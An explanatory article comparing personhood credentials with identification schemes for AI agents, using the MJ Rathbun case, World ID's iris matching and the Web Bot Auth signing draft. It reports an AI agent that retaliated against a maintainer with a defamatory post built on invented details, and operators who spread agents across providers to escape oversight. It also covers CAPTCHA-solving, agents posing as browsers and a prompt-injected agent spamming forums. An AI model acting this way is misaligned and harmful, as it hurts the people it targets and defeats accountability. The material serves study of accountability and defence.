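# Personhood credentials and AI agent identification compared

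## Why websites need to tell people and AI agents apart

Personhood credentials and AI agent identification both aim to keep online activity accountable now that software can act online much as people do. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The issuer, such as a government office or a company, grants the credential after a check, and the service provider is the website or service that requests it and relies on it. Agent identification attaches a name, a signature or a registry entry to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as buying, posting or writing code, with little supervision. The identifier may also name whoever runs the agent. Researchers proposed both schemes in roughly their present form in 2024, when agents still struggled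 with simple tasks. Two years later, agents were sending code to open-source projects and publishing blog posts about the people who rejected that code.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain it, and users download it about 130 million times a month. Like other open-source projects, it had received a surge of poor contributions from people using AI coding tools, so the maintainers began to require that any new code involve a human who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. According to Willison (2026), the submission was clearly AI-generated and answered an issue that the project had marked as a good one for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission.

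The agent, named MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him, presented invented details as fact, and blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. It later posted an apology but left the attack online. The code request, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity.

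Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines to operate agents. Shambaugh wrote that hundreds of thousands of personal computers already had such software, and that no central actor could shut the agents down. The operator came forward anonymously, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing, and supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator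 denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

Outsiders can't check this account because the operator gave no name and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack unprompted, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account has since become inactive. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, lists the deployer as unknown in its entry for the case, *Incident 1373*.

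### Two failures and four tasks

Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, treats Rathbun as an example of what she calls attribution collapse. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, she explains that observers can no longer tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, working as that person's tool or substituting its own judgment for theirs, so responsibility becomes hazy. They don't know who the agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. DiResta quotes Shambaugh's complaint that, in practice, "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible".

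Many agents have a deployer that people can turn to as well as the user. A deployer is an organisation that runs an AI system for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and it can see what the system does and shut it off. Rathbun had no deployer in this sense other than its own user. (The incident database uses the word more loosely, for whoever started the agent.) The companies that supplied the models were closer to the agent than anyone else, but each saw only part of what it did.

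The other failure DiResta describes is Sybil collapse. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants. Convincing agents make this easy, which threatens any process that counts people, such as petitions, product reviews, public consultations and votes in online organisations. The problem is older than today's AI. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly 18 million bot-generated comments compromised the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, and the software behind them was crude by current standards. More recently, the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel cancelled a logo redesign after an online backlash. One analysis that DiResta cites suggested that bots had produced 49% of the negative commentary. Real customers disliked the logo too, but the bots inflated the number of people who appeared to dislike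 it.

These failures call for different information. The maintainers saw at once that Rathbun, a single account, was probably an AI, but this did not help Shambaugh find its operator. An agency facing a flood of fake comments needs to know that each commenter is a different person, but not who they are.

Accountability therefore divides into four tasks:

- Counting the actors means establishing how many distinct people or agents are taking part.
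- Attributing an act means linking it to the software that performed it and to the principal or deployer behind that software.
- Stopping the actor means ending the activity and preventing a return under a new name.
- Obtaining redress means that the injured person gets a correction, compensation or some other remedy from somebody.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut a system down, and that an injured party may lack the information to seek recourse. Adler and colleagues are mainly concerned with letting websites set limits per person.

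A scheme can succeed at one task and fail at another. A forum can ban an account without learning who owns it, and a victim who knows who ran an agent may still have no practical way to get redress from that person. The maintainers could refuse Rathbun's code, but the operator controlled the machine it ran on. Shambaugh received two apologies as redress, one from the software and one, which he thought half-hearted, from an anonymous person.

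### Why older checks fall short

The best-known check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle dating from the early 2000s that people should find easy and programs hard. Bot operators have long passed the puzzles on to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each, so many websites aimed only to make abuse too expensive to be worthwhile. AI has been quickly weakening that protection. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the leading agents still performed far below human level. By the end of that year, *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models could solve picture-recognition puzzles at about the cost and speed of a human. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, and the best passed nine in ten on clean web pages.

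CAPTCHAs still have some use. The other seven models did much worse, and success rates fell on cluttered pages and fell again when the agent had to leave a plausible trail of actions as well as give the right answer. When Wang and colleagues redesigned one of the easy puzzles, strong models that had nearly always solved it stopped solving it. But later models may solve puzzles that current ones can't, and Adler and colleagues expect it to become increasingly hard to design puzzles that everyone can solve and AI cannot. Even a CAPTCHA that no AI could solve would show only that a human was present for a few seconds. The same human could come back a thousand times, or solve the puzzle and hand the account to an agent.

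Many sites ask for a phone number because phone numbers are a little scarcer than email addresses. But anyone can now get virtual numbers, and a determined person can collect enough to open many accounts. Using the same number on several sites also makes a person easier to track across them.

Sites that want more certainty ask for a selfie with a driving licence, or for a video call. AI tools can produce a realistic picture of anyone holding a fake licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Live video can also be faked. An employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video meeting in which the finance chief and several colleagues were deepfakes. These checks also make honest users reveal their face and legal name, when the site may only have wanted to know that they are real people.

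Users can strip out many of the labels on AI-made content, such as hidden watermarks or records of a file's origin, and nobody can make every freely downloadable model add them. These labels also describe only the content, not who or what posted it. Adler and colleagues give the example of a large group of fake accounts that only repost things real people have written. The accounts create a false impression of a crowd even though none of the content is AI-made. Readers could already guess that AI wrote Rathbun's post, so a label would have added little.

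Websites could instead make everyone show legal identification. A legal digital ID establishes which legally recognised person its holder is, as a passport does. Estonia's national card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online and is not meant to hide which citizen is signing. A personhood credential deliberately withholds the holder's name, while an agent identifier describes software and may also name its operator. Withholding the name matters to someone like the activist in DiResta's article, who lives under an authoritarian government and may need to prove that she is human without revealing who she is. Adler and colleagues worry that institutions without better tools will fall back on legal identity, and they point to a 2024 Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal names. Legal IDs are easy to confuse with personhood credentials, partly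 because a person may use a passport to obtain a personhood credential, in which case the issuer sees the passport but the website does not.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both schemes rely on cryptographic tools, including digital signatures. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. A valid signature therefore shows that the message came from whoever controls the secret key, but someone trustworthy still has to vouch for who that is.

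The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In DiResta's example, a person proves that they are a student without giving their name or university. The holder of a personhood credential can likewise prove to a website that they have a valid one without showing which one.

Cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s. These let a holder prove one fact, such as being over 18, and keep everything else private. Blockchain communities later developed a related idea to solve a different problem. Anyone can join an open blockchain under as many names as they like, so a rule of one vote per account invites Sybil attacks. The usual defence is to tie influence to computing power ("proof of work") or holdings of the currency ("proof of stake"). "Proof of personhood", a term in use by 2017, meant tying it to being human,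 with one identity each. Because these systems distributed cryptocurrency or votes, they often sought a single worldwide identity for each person, sometimes using biometrics. In August 2024 Adler, DiResta and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Oxford and elsewhere combined the privacy of anonymous credentials with a looser rule on uniqueness, under which each issuer gives a person only one credential but there can be several issuers. Their argument relies on the claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography. Tobin South, one of the group, illustrated the offline limit in MIT News' *3 Questions* by saying that an AI cannot turn up at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences.

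Proposals for identifying agents are more recent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested tracking agents through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their identifier extends watermarking from text and images to everything an agent does, including its requests to a bank or booking site, and could link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, later the same year, Chan and colleagues proposed identifying each running instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compared this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to find that plane's maintenance and incident history. Because any attacker could copy a bare name, they looked to digital signatures. They also distinguished their proposal from proof of personhood, which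 anonymously verifies a unique human and does not identify AI systems. They recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with agents that have no ID still allowed to use services.

Most of this work assumes that an agent has a deployer who can attach the identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses what happens without one, and describes a situation close to Rathbun's two years before it happened. Chan and colleagues wrote that users may run downloadable agents on their own hardware, or combine systems from different deployers so that no single part seems significant enough to watch, and that a malicious actor could do so deliberately to avoid detection. They suggested that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments of such agents. Those companies would probably not notice a single agent on somebody's own computer.

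## How a personhood credential is issued and used

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential, which should let a website count people without letting anyone track them. The first is a credential limit, under which an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer needs an effective way to check whether an applicant already has one, and it must either make credentials expire or check periodically that the original holder still controls them. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, meaning that each person has a stable alias that differs for each service, so neither the services nor the issuer can connect a person's activity, even if they pool their records. A service learns only that its visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used this credential there before.

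Limiting each person to one credential conflicts with protecting their privacy. To refuse a second credential, an issuer must keep some record of everyone who has enrolled, and that record could help someone trace them. Designers therefore try to separate the record of who has enrolled from the record of what people later do. A person enrols once with an issuer and can then use the credential at any number of services.

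### Enrolment and the roots of trust

At enrolment, the issuer has to establish that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The kind of evidence it relies on is its root of trust. This evidence usually goes back to an offline event, where AI cannot pass as a person, but the applicant doesn't have to meet the issuer. A passport is enough, because its holder at some point completed in-person steps to get it.

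Many passports now contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the state. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, so a realistic picture of a passport is not enough to enrol. The United Nations oversees the standard, which helps issuers check passports from many countries in the same way. US identity cards generally lack such a chip, and their holders often have to send a photo or video, which AI can fake.

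The issuer can record that somebody has used a passport number without recording which credential that person received. It can then refuse a second application with the same passport. But a person with two nationalities can have two passports, and a renewed passport often has a new number, so the issuer may need a further check for duplicates. An identity document shows that a state has recognised its holder as a distinct person, and that evidence is only as reliable as the state's own checks. Adler and colleagues point out that a passport is better evidence than a library card because passports are harder to collect in quantity.

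A government could issue a document-based credential. For example, it could offer each person with a tax number one credential and have no way of tracing its use. Adler and colleagues single out the Person Credential of British Columbia, Canada, as a particularly relevant existing system. A private issuer could also rely on government documents, and developers have already built zero-knowledge proofs on top of passport chips.

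Biometrics offer a more direct test of uniqueness. The issuer measures a physical feature that stays the same over time and differs between people, such as the iris, palm or fingerprint, and compares it with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. Almost everyone can provide such a measurement, but the issuer has to trust the scanner, and it is hard for outsiders to confirm that a purpose-built device has no back door. Matching a face to a stored photograph shows only that the applicant resembles the person in the photograph, not whether that person has already enrolled under another name.

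Some issuers could rely on vouching, starting with a group of people they already trust, perhaps because they attended a gathering in person, and then accepting anyone whom enough trusted members vouch for. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that they have only one credential, because someone with separate circles of friends at work, at home and in an online game might get a credential through each. A biometric check would help, but people may have chosen a vouching system to avoid one.

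Device attestation is a signed statement, usually from the manufacturer's system, that a request comes from a genuine phone or security key. A service can use it to tell two devices apart, but not to confirm that two different people own them or that a person is holding either one. If one program controlled fifty phones, the service would count fifty devices. Adler and colleagues reject hardware identifiers as a basis for counting people because devices aren't scarce enough. A device is still a good place to keep a credential after the issuer has checked the person in some other way.

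### How World enrols people

World, formerly Worldcoin, has deployed a biometric system on a large scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project. Its scanner, the Orb, is a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises before the person receives a credential called a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*).

According to the *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) of Tools for Humanity, the company that built the Orb, the device uses the photographs to calculate an iris code, a string of ones and zeros that describes the pattern of the iris. It then signs and encrypts the data, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy after a few seconds. World used to delete the images by default. According to a copy of its white paper hosted by WorldDAO, the phone now keeps the images and the iris code so that the user can later prove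 they are the person who enrolled.

The system must also compare the new iris code with everyone else's. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* explains that two scans of the same iris may differ, so the system has to allow for variation. It does this by measuring the Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a distance of two. Codes from the same iris should differ in few positions, while codes from different irises differ in roughly half, as two series of coin tosses would. If the distance falls below a threshold, the system treats the two codes as the same person.

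The threshold must be chosen carefully because the system compares each newcomer with so many enrolled people. If the codes of two different people matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with 18 million others would have about a 1.8% chance of a false match. A stricter threshold would prevent some false matches but would let more people enrol twice.

Because matching is approximate, World also can't keep only a list of used codes in scrambled form, as an issuer could with passport numbers. It needs data it can compare, so it uses multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without any of them seeing the underlying data. Each works on a share of the data that looks random by itself. The stored data are safe only while the organisations don't combine their shares.

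According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the blockchain company Nethermind stores the anonymised iris data and runs the comparison together with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation operates any of the computers. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives a top speed of 50 million comparisons a second, fast enough to check a newcomer against 18 million stored codes in under half a second. The system does not reveal the Hamming distances.

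Tools for Humanity tells users that they alone have a copy of their personal data. This fairly describes the photographs, but data derived from every iris remain in the shared database. Users who delete everything from their phone don't erase the record of their iris's enrollment, which the system needs to enforce the credential limit.

Nearly 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, had verified themselves by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tools for Humanity ultimately wants to verify everybody. World IDs outnumber verified people. In April 2025, World reported more than 26.1 million IDs, but only 12.35 million belonged to people who had visited an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. Regulators in several countries have ordered the project to stop scanning or delete data.

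World now offers weaker proofs as well. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) lists three types of proof. Proof of Human requires an Orb and shows that the holder is a unique person. Proof of Presence needs only a quick phone check, and Proof of Attributes uses a government credential to confirm a detail such as age or nationality. In 2025, Worldcoin's documentation rated a check for a unique mobile device as "medium" evidence of humanness, below an iris scan. A website that accepts only the phone check can't assume that each World ID user is a different person.

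### How a service recognises a returning visitor

This scheme simplifies the one that Adler and colleagues sketch. When Ana enrols, her phone generates a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret. The phone uses *s* to calculate a public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid credentials. The issuer lets Ana add only one key and never sees *s*. It also avoids storing details, such as the time of enrolment, that could connect her passport to her place on the list.

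Ana now wants to join a forum, which is service *A*. Her phone calculates a tag:

*T* = H(*s*, *A*)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but changing any part of the input gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the input from the string. Cryptographers call a tag of this kind a nullifier. The idea comes from digital cash, where a similar tag stops people from spending the same coin twice.

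The phone sends *T* to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret *s* whose public key is on the issuer's list, and *T* = H(*s*, *A*)." The forum can check the proof without learning *s* or which key on the list is Ana's. The proof must show that the same *s* satisfies both parts of the statement. If Ana only had to show that her key was on the list, she could invent a new tag for each visit. If she only had to show that she had calculated the tag correctly, she could use a secret that no issuer had approved.

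Here is what happens when Ana and another person, Ben, use their credentials. Real tags are much longer than these.

| Event | Tag | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ana joins the forum | 7f3a | The tag is new, so the forum opens an account |
| Ana tries to open a second account | 7f3a | The forum already has this tag and refuses |
| Ben joins the forum | e08d | The tag is new, so the forum opens an account |
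| The forum bans Ana and she tries to return | 7f3a | The forum finds the tag on its ban list and refuses |
| Ana joins an online shop | 41c9 | The shop opens an account and can't connect it to 7f3a |

The forum has banned Ana without finding out who she is. If GitHub had required a personhood credential to open MJ Rathbun's account, it could have stopped the operator from opening another account with the same credential. The operator would have stayed anonymous, and the agent would have kept running on the operator's machine.

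If the forum and the shop compare records, they find two unrelated strings. The issuer can't help them, even if it remembers which public key belongs to Ana, because calculating her tags requires *s*. Her phone has to generate this secret because an issuer that generated it and kept a copy could calculate Ana's tag at every service and ask each one what she had done. The scheme hides only the use of the credential. If Ana gives both sites the same email address, or both recognise her browser, they can still connect her accounts.

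The simple formula is safe only if nobody can guess *s*. Some systems calculate tags from an existing identifier, such as a passport number or the name of a Google account. Anyone who can calculate H could then try one identifier after another until a tag matched. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, addresses this by adding a secret key split among several servers. The user's device disguises the identifier before sending it, so the servers never see it. The servers apply their key, and the device removes the disguise from the result to get the tag. The proposal uses several servers because a single server with the whole key could test every possible identifier by itself.

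World users' phones also calculate their tags with help from outside servers. In its documentation for programmers, World describes a tag that depends on the user, the service and an action, such as opening an account. Including the action gives a service more control over what it counts but can also weaken a ban. If the forum changed the action from "open account" to "join", Ana would get a new tag and could return.

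In an example from the Ethereum Foundation, a service limits each user to one session a day by making the tag depend on the service, the action "daily-session" and the date. A second attempt on Monday produces the same tag and fails. On Tuesday the user has a new tag that the service can't connect to Monday's, so it can't track users from day to day, but a ban on Monday's tag also expires at midnight. Tags can also be too general. If two services asked for the same tag, they could use it to track people across both.

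World therefore uses different proofs for signing up and for returning. According to the comments in World's code, a "uniqueness proof" uses an action that the service chooses, so each person has one tag for that action. A "session proof" uses a random action, and its tag is not evidence of uniqueness. A service that asked only for session proofs could recognise a returning account but couldn't tell whether one person had opened ten accounts.

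Personhood credentials don't work if someone can forge the proofs. Earlier versions of World ID used Semaphore, a protocol from the Ethereum Foundation. In September 2026, World released a new toolkit for creating proofs, and its spokesperson told The Block (2026) that the best-known attacks, including those using quantum computers, should remain infeasible. That claim supports the assumption that AI can't break the cryptography, but cryptography doesn't stop someone from stealing a phone or an issuer from enrolling the wrong person.

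### Why several issuers may be better than one

Ana had one credential in the example, but she may be able to get others, because the credential limit applies to each issuer separately. If a service accepts credentials from *k* issuers and allows *m* accounts for each credential, one person can hold at most *k* × *m* accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, the maximum is three. If the service allows three accounts per credential, so that people can keep their work and hobbies apart, the maximum rises to nine, or to thirty if it also accepts ten issuers.

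Adler and colleagues accept this multiplication because they consider both extremes worse. If people could get unlimited credentials, issuers would need to know less about them, but services couldn't limit anything. With only one issuer, the limit would be strict, but anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. Losing a credential would also be more serious because no one else could issue another. World is close to being a single issuer for Orb credentials. According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, Tools for Humanity is the only distributor of Orbs, although the company says it eventually wants third parties to take on both the Orb and the issuing of World IDs.

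A limit of three credentials per person is low enough to stop mass fake commenting. With three issuers and one comment per credential, whoever sent the nearly 18 million fake comments on net neutrality would have needed credentials from about six million people. But three is too many for a close vote, because someone with all three credentials would have three times the influence of someone with one. An organisation holding such a vote would have to accept a single issuer or find a way to detect people with several credentials.

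Services can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers carefully. If two states each give credentials only to their own residents, few people will qualify for both, so accepting both brings in more users without letting most of them open a second account. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether its holder already has a credential from one of the others. Adler and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved. Some people choose one issuer to avoid another and may not want the two to exchange information about them.

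### Expiry, recovery and repeated checks

Credentials get lost and stolen, and some holders give theirs to other people. An issuer can respond by making credentials expire quickly, so that a thief has less time to use a stolen one and its owner doesn't have to wait long for a replacement. World's code includes a minimum expiry time in each proof, so a service can require a credential that is still valid.

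Recovering a lost credential is difficult if the issuer kept no record linking Ana to her key, because it can't tell which key to cancel when she loses her phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, hardware tokens or security questions whose answers don't identify her. They also suggest that an issuer might accept an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy, particularly if people can turn to another issuer.

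In the simple scheme, if Ana replaces her credential and her new phone generates a new secret, all her tags change. She can no longer prove that she owns her old accounts, and any service that banned her will treat her as a new person. The same would happen each time a credential expired and the issuer replaced it with one based on a new secret, so frequent expiry would protect people against thieves but shorten bans. To avoid this, the tags have to depend on something that stays the same when the phone or key changes. Version 4 of World ID, released in April 2026, moved in this direction. It replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that the user can recover, use on several devices and protect with new keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

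Even a valid credential on the right phone shows only that a person enrolled, not that the same person is typing now. Ana could pass the forum's check and then rent her account to a stranger or have an AI agent write all her posts. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and tells it to deceive people. The credential limits the swindler to one or a few profiles and lets the site keep them out after it catches them, but it doesn't protect the first victim.

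Repeated checks can narrow this gap. World introduced one for Zoom calls, aimed at frauds like the deepfaked meeting at Arup. According to Torpey, it compares the face that the Orb photographed, a selfie taken in the World ID app and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears beside the participant's picture. But the user doesn't have to repeat the check for every call, because the badge stays active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days.

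## How an AI agent is labelled, signed and registered

Suppose Ana asks Tripbot, a fictional AI agent that a travel company runs for its customers, to book her a hotel room. The hotel may want to know whether the visitor to its website is an AI, which agent it is, and who is responsible if the booking goes wrong. Answering each question requires a different design.

A label shows that the visitor is an AI. It doesn't distinguish Tripbot from any other agent, so the hotel could admit or refuse all agents but couldn't ban one that had misbehaved. An identifier lets the hotel recognise Tripbot when it returns and look up its record, but the hotel may still not know who runs it. A registry entry connects the identifier to a person or company that has accepted responsibility for the agent. The hotel still has to check that the request came from the registered agent and not an impostor. Only a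 grant of authority from Ana could show that she wanted this room at this price.

### Labels that anyone can copy

Every browser sends websites a line of text, called the User-Agent string, that gives its name and version. AI companies use the same line to label their agents. OpenAI's software, for example, gives the name "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page for someone. An agent that does only this is self-declared, because anyone can put the same name in their own program. An agent can also give the name of an ordinary browser, sometimes just so that pages display properly.

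*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documentation that 21 of 30 agents are labelled as AI by default. Six of the 30 openly used browser-like names with home or local network addresses, which makes their traffic look like a person's. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that some browsing agents run on users' own machines and never identify themselves, so voluntary schemes don't cover them. Some laws require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which AI it is.

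### An ID for each running instance

Chan and colleagues' agent ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has the form *system:instance*. Ana's session might be "tripbot-2:8c41", where "tripbot-2" identifies the version of Tripbot and "8c41" identifies her session. They suggest that deployers start with three attributes: a system card, which describes what the system can do and how it performed in tests; a database of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. An ID could also include safety certificates or the user's identity. Access would vary by attribute, so the hotel might see a certificate while only public authorities could see who the user was.

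Identifying the model alone wouldn't be enough, because two instances of the same system can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker takes over one of them. Suppose another customer's Tripbot reads a web page containing hidden commands and starts posting spam on travel forums. If both instances had only the name "tripbot-2", the forums would have to block both or neither. Existing access keys separate users, but usually only within one service, so if one forum cancels the agent's key, the agent can still move to another. With an instance ID, several forums could report the same ID to the travel company, which could shut down that session and tell its user.

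The links between instances are meant for cases like telephone fraud. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to run a scam, and the agent creates sub-agents through several deployers to make the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. But the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues expect the IDs mainly to save time. A careful fraudster would run the agents privately or choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect agents without IDs.

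An ID is useful only if the hotel can rely on it. Chan and colleagues consider three ways to attack one:

| Threat | How it might happen to Tripbot | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone alters the ID on its way to the hotel, perhaps to remove a past incident | An encrypted connection, like those that protect online banking |
| ID spoofing | An attacker makes up an ID and claims that the travel company issued it | The company signs its IDs, and a trusted third party confirms which public key is the company's |
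| Instance spoofing | An attacker copies Tripbot's real ID and attaches it to another agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and each thing the instance sends |

To prevent instance spoofing, the signature has to cover both the ID and the particular message. A signature on the ID alone isn't enough, because a copy of the signed ID has the same valid signature. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA as a possible model. This standard ties a record of origin to a particular image or other piece of content.

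An ID can withstand all three attacks and still be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original launch, so a genuine ID linking to that card would have been out of date.

### How a website checks a signed request

The closest system in use is Web Bot Auth, which lets automated software sign its requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

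If Tripbot used the system, a request would go as follows:

1. The travel company generates a pair of keys, which is also the first step in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* guide for bot operators. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one in a list at a standard location on its own website.
2. When Tripbot requests a page from the hotel, it adds three lines. One gives the location of the key list. Another states which parts of the request the signature covers, which key made it, and when it was created and expires. The third is the signature.
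3. The hotel's website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the key list, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can save the list for later requests.
4. The hotel applies its own policy. It might let Tripbot search for rooms, limit it to a certain number of requests a minute, or refuse it.

If the travel company's website is down, the hotel may be unable to get the key it needs to complete the check. An August version of the draft by Meunier and Major calls such a request "unverified", rather than "verified" or "invalid", and advises websites to treat that status as one signal among others.

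The hotel also has to record where it found each key. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own website and the hotel saves it. The attacker then signs a request with this key but claims that the key is at the travel company's location. If the hotel checked only whether it had saved the key, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to the travel company, which would have no way of noticing. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the key and its location as a pair.

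According to the minutes of an IETF (2025) meeting in Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key on their own website. The current draft recommends that a website hosting a list of public keys sign the list with the private key matching each one, which someone who had only copied the public keys couldn't do.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid signature isn't evidence that an AI is involved.

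The signature may also cover as little as the hotel's domain and the location of the key list, which leaves out the page, the type of request and its contents. Anyone who obtained the signature from Tripbot's room search could use it to send the hotel a different request, such as a cancellation, until the signature expired. This is a form of instance spoofing. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours and encourages operators to sign the page and type of request as well. To protect the contents, an operator must also add and sign a digest, which is a short string calculated from them.

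If someone steals the secret key, the travel company can remove the matching public key from its list, but websites that saved the list will go on accepting the stolen key until they fetch a new copy. In the draft's example, websites may keep a copy for a day. The protocol gives the company no way to warn them.

Web Bot Auth is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. Dishonest operators can abandon one web address and publish new keys at another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Ana couldn't return to the forum after it banned her because her issuer had given her only one credential, but nobody limits operators to one web address. If MJ Rathbun's operator had signed the agent's requests with keys published on an anonymous website, GitHub could have recognised the agent each time without learning who ran it.

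### Signatures and published addresses

Websites already had another way to check an agent's name. Many companies publish the internet addresses that their bots use, and a website can check whether a request comes from one of them. A stranger can copy Tripbot's name but can't easily send requests and receive replies through the travel company's addresses. An agent that passes this check is a verified agent, even though it has signed nothing. Passing can matter a great deal to the agent's user. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that an AI company's own software, using a published address, received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to a self-declared copy.

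Address lists have practical weaknesses. Companies often rent their addresses from cloud providers, and there may be little to connect a published address to the company using it. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. A signature works from any address, so the travel company could move its servers without asking every hotel to update a list. Someone running an agent at home could also sign its requests if they had somewhere to publish a key. A separate draft submitted to the IETF offers guidance for companies that host key lists for other people's agents. Chan and colleagues suggested something similar for IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates websites need for encrypted connections.

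In late 2026, signatures still supplement address checks. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test in which Google signs only some of the requests from some of the agents on its servers, and it advises websites to keep checking addresses. It also states that the major bot-detection services can already check signatures. Few agents sign their requests, however. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent did. Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned and warn websites not to infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, including whether the sender is human.

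The standard is also unfinished. At the Montréal meeting in November 2025, several participants objected that the working group should first define the problem and its intended uses. The document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group took over the draft on 1 September 2026. The group can still change or replace it.

Cloudflare had already introduced a category called "signed agents" in August 2025, for agents that take instructions from many users and sign their requests. Lee named the first four in *The age of agents*: ChatGPT agent, the open-source tool Goose, and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In July 2026 Cloudflare merged the category into its wider list of "Verified bots", which accepts either signatures or address checks.

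### Who keeps the register

That list is also a register. To get on it, an operator fills in an online form and must meet conditions beyond having a checkable name. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the bot must keep its request rate reasonable, must not have attacked sites, and must obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that bots should avoid. The public directory records what each bot does, such as searching the web, collecting text to train models or making purchases for users.

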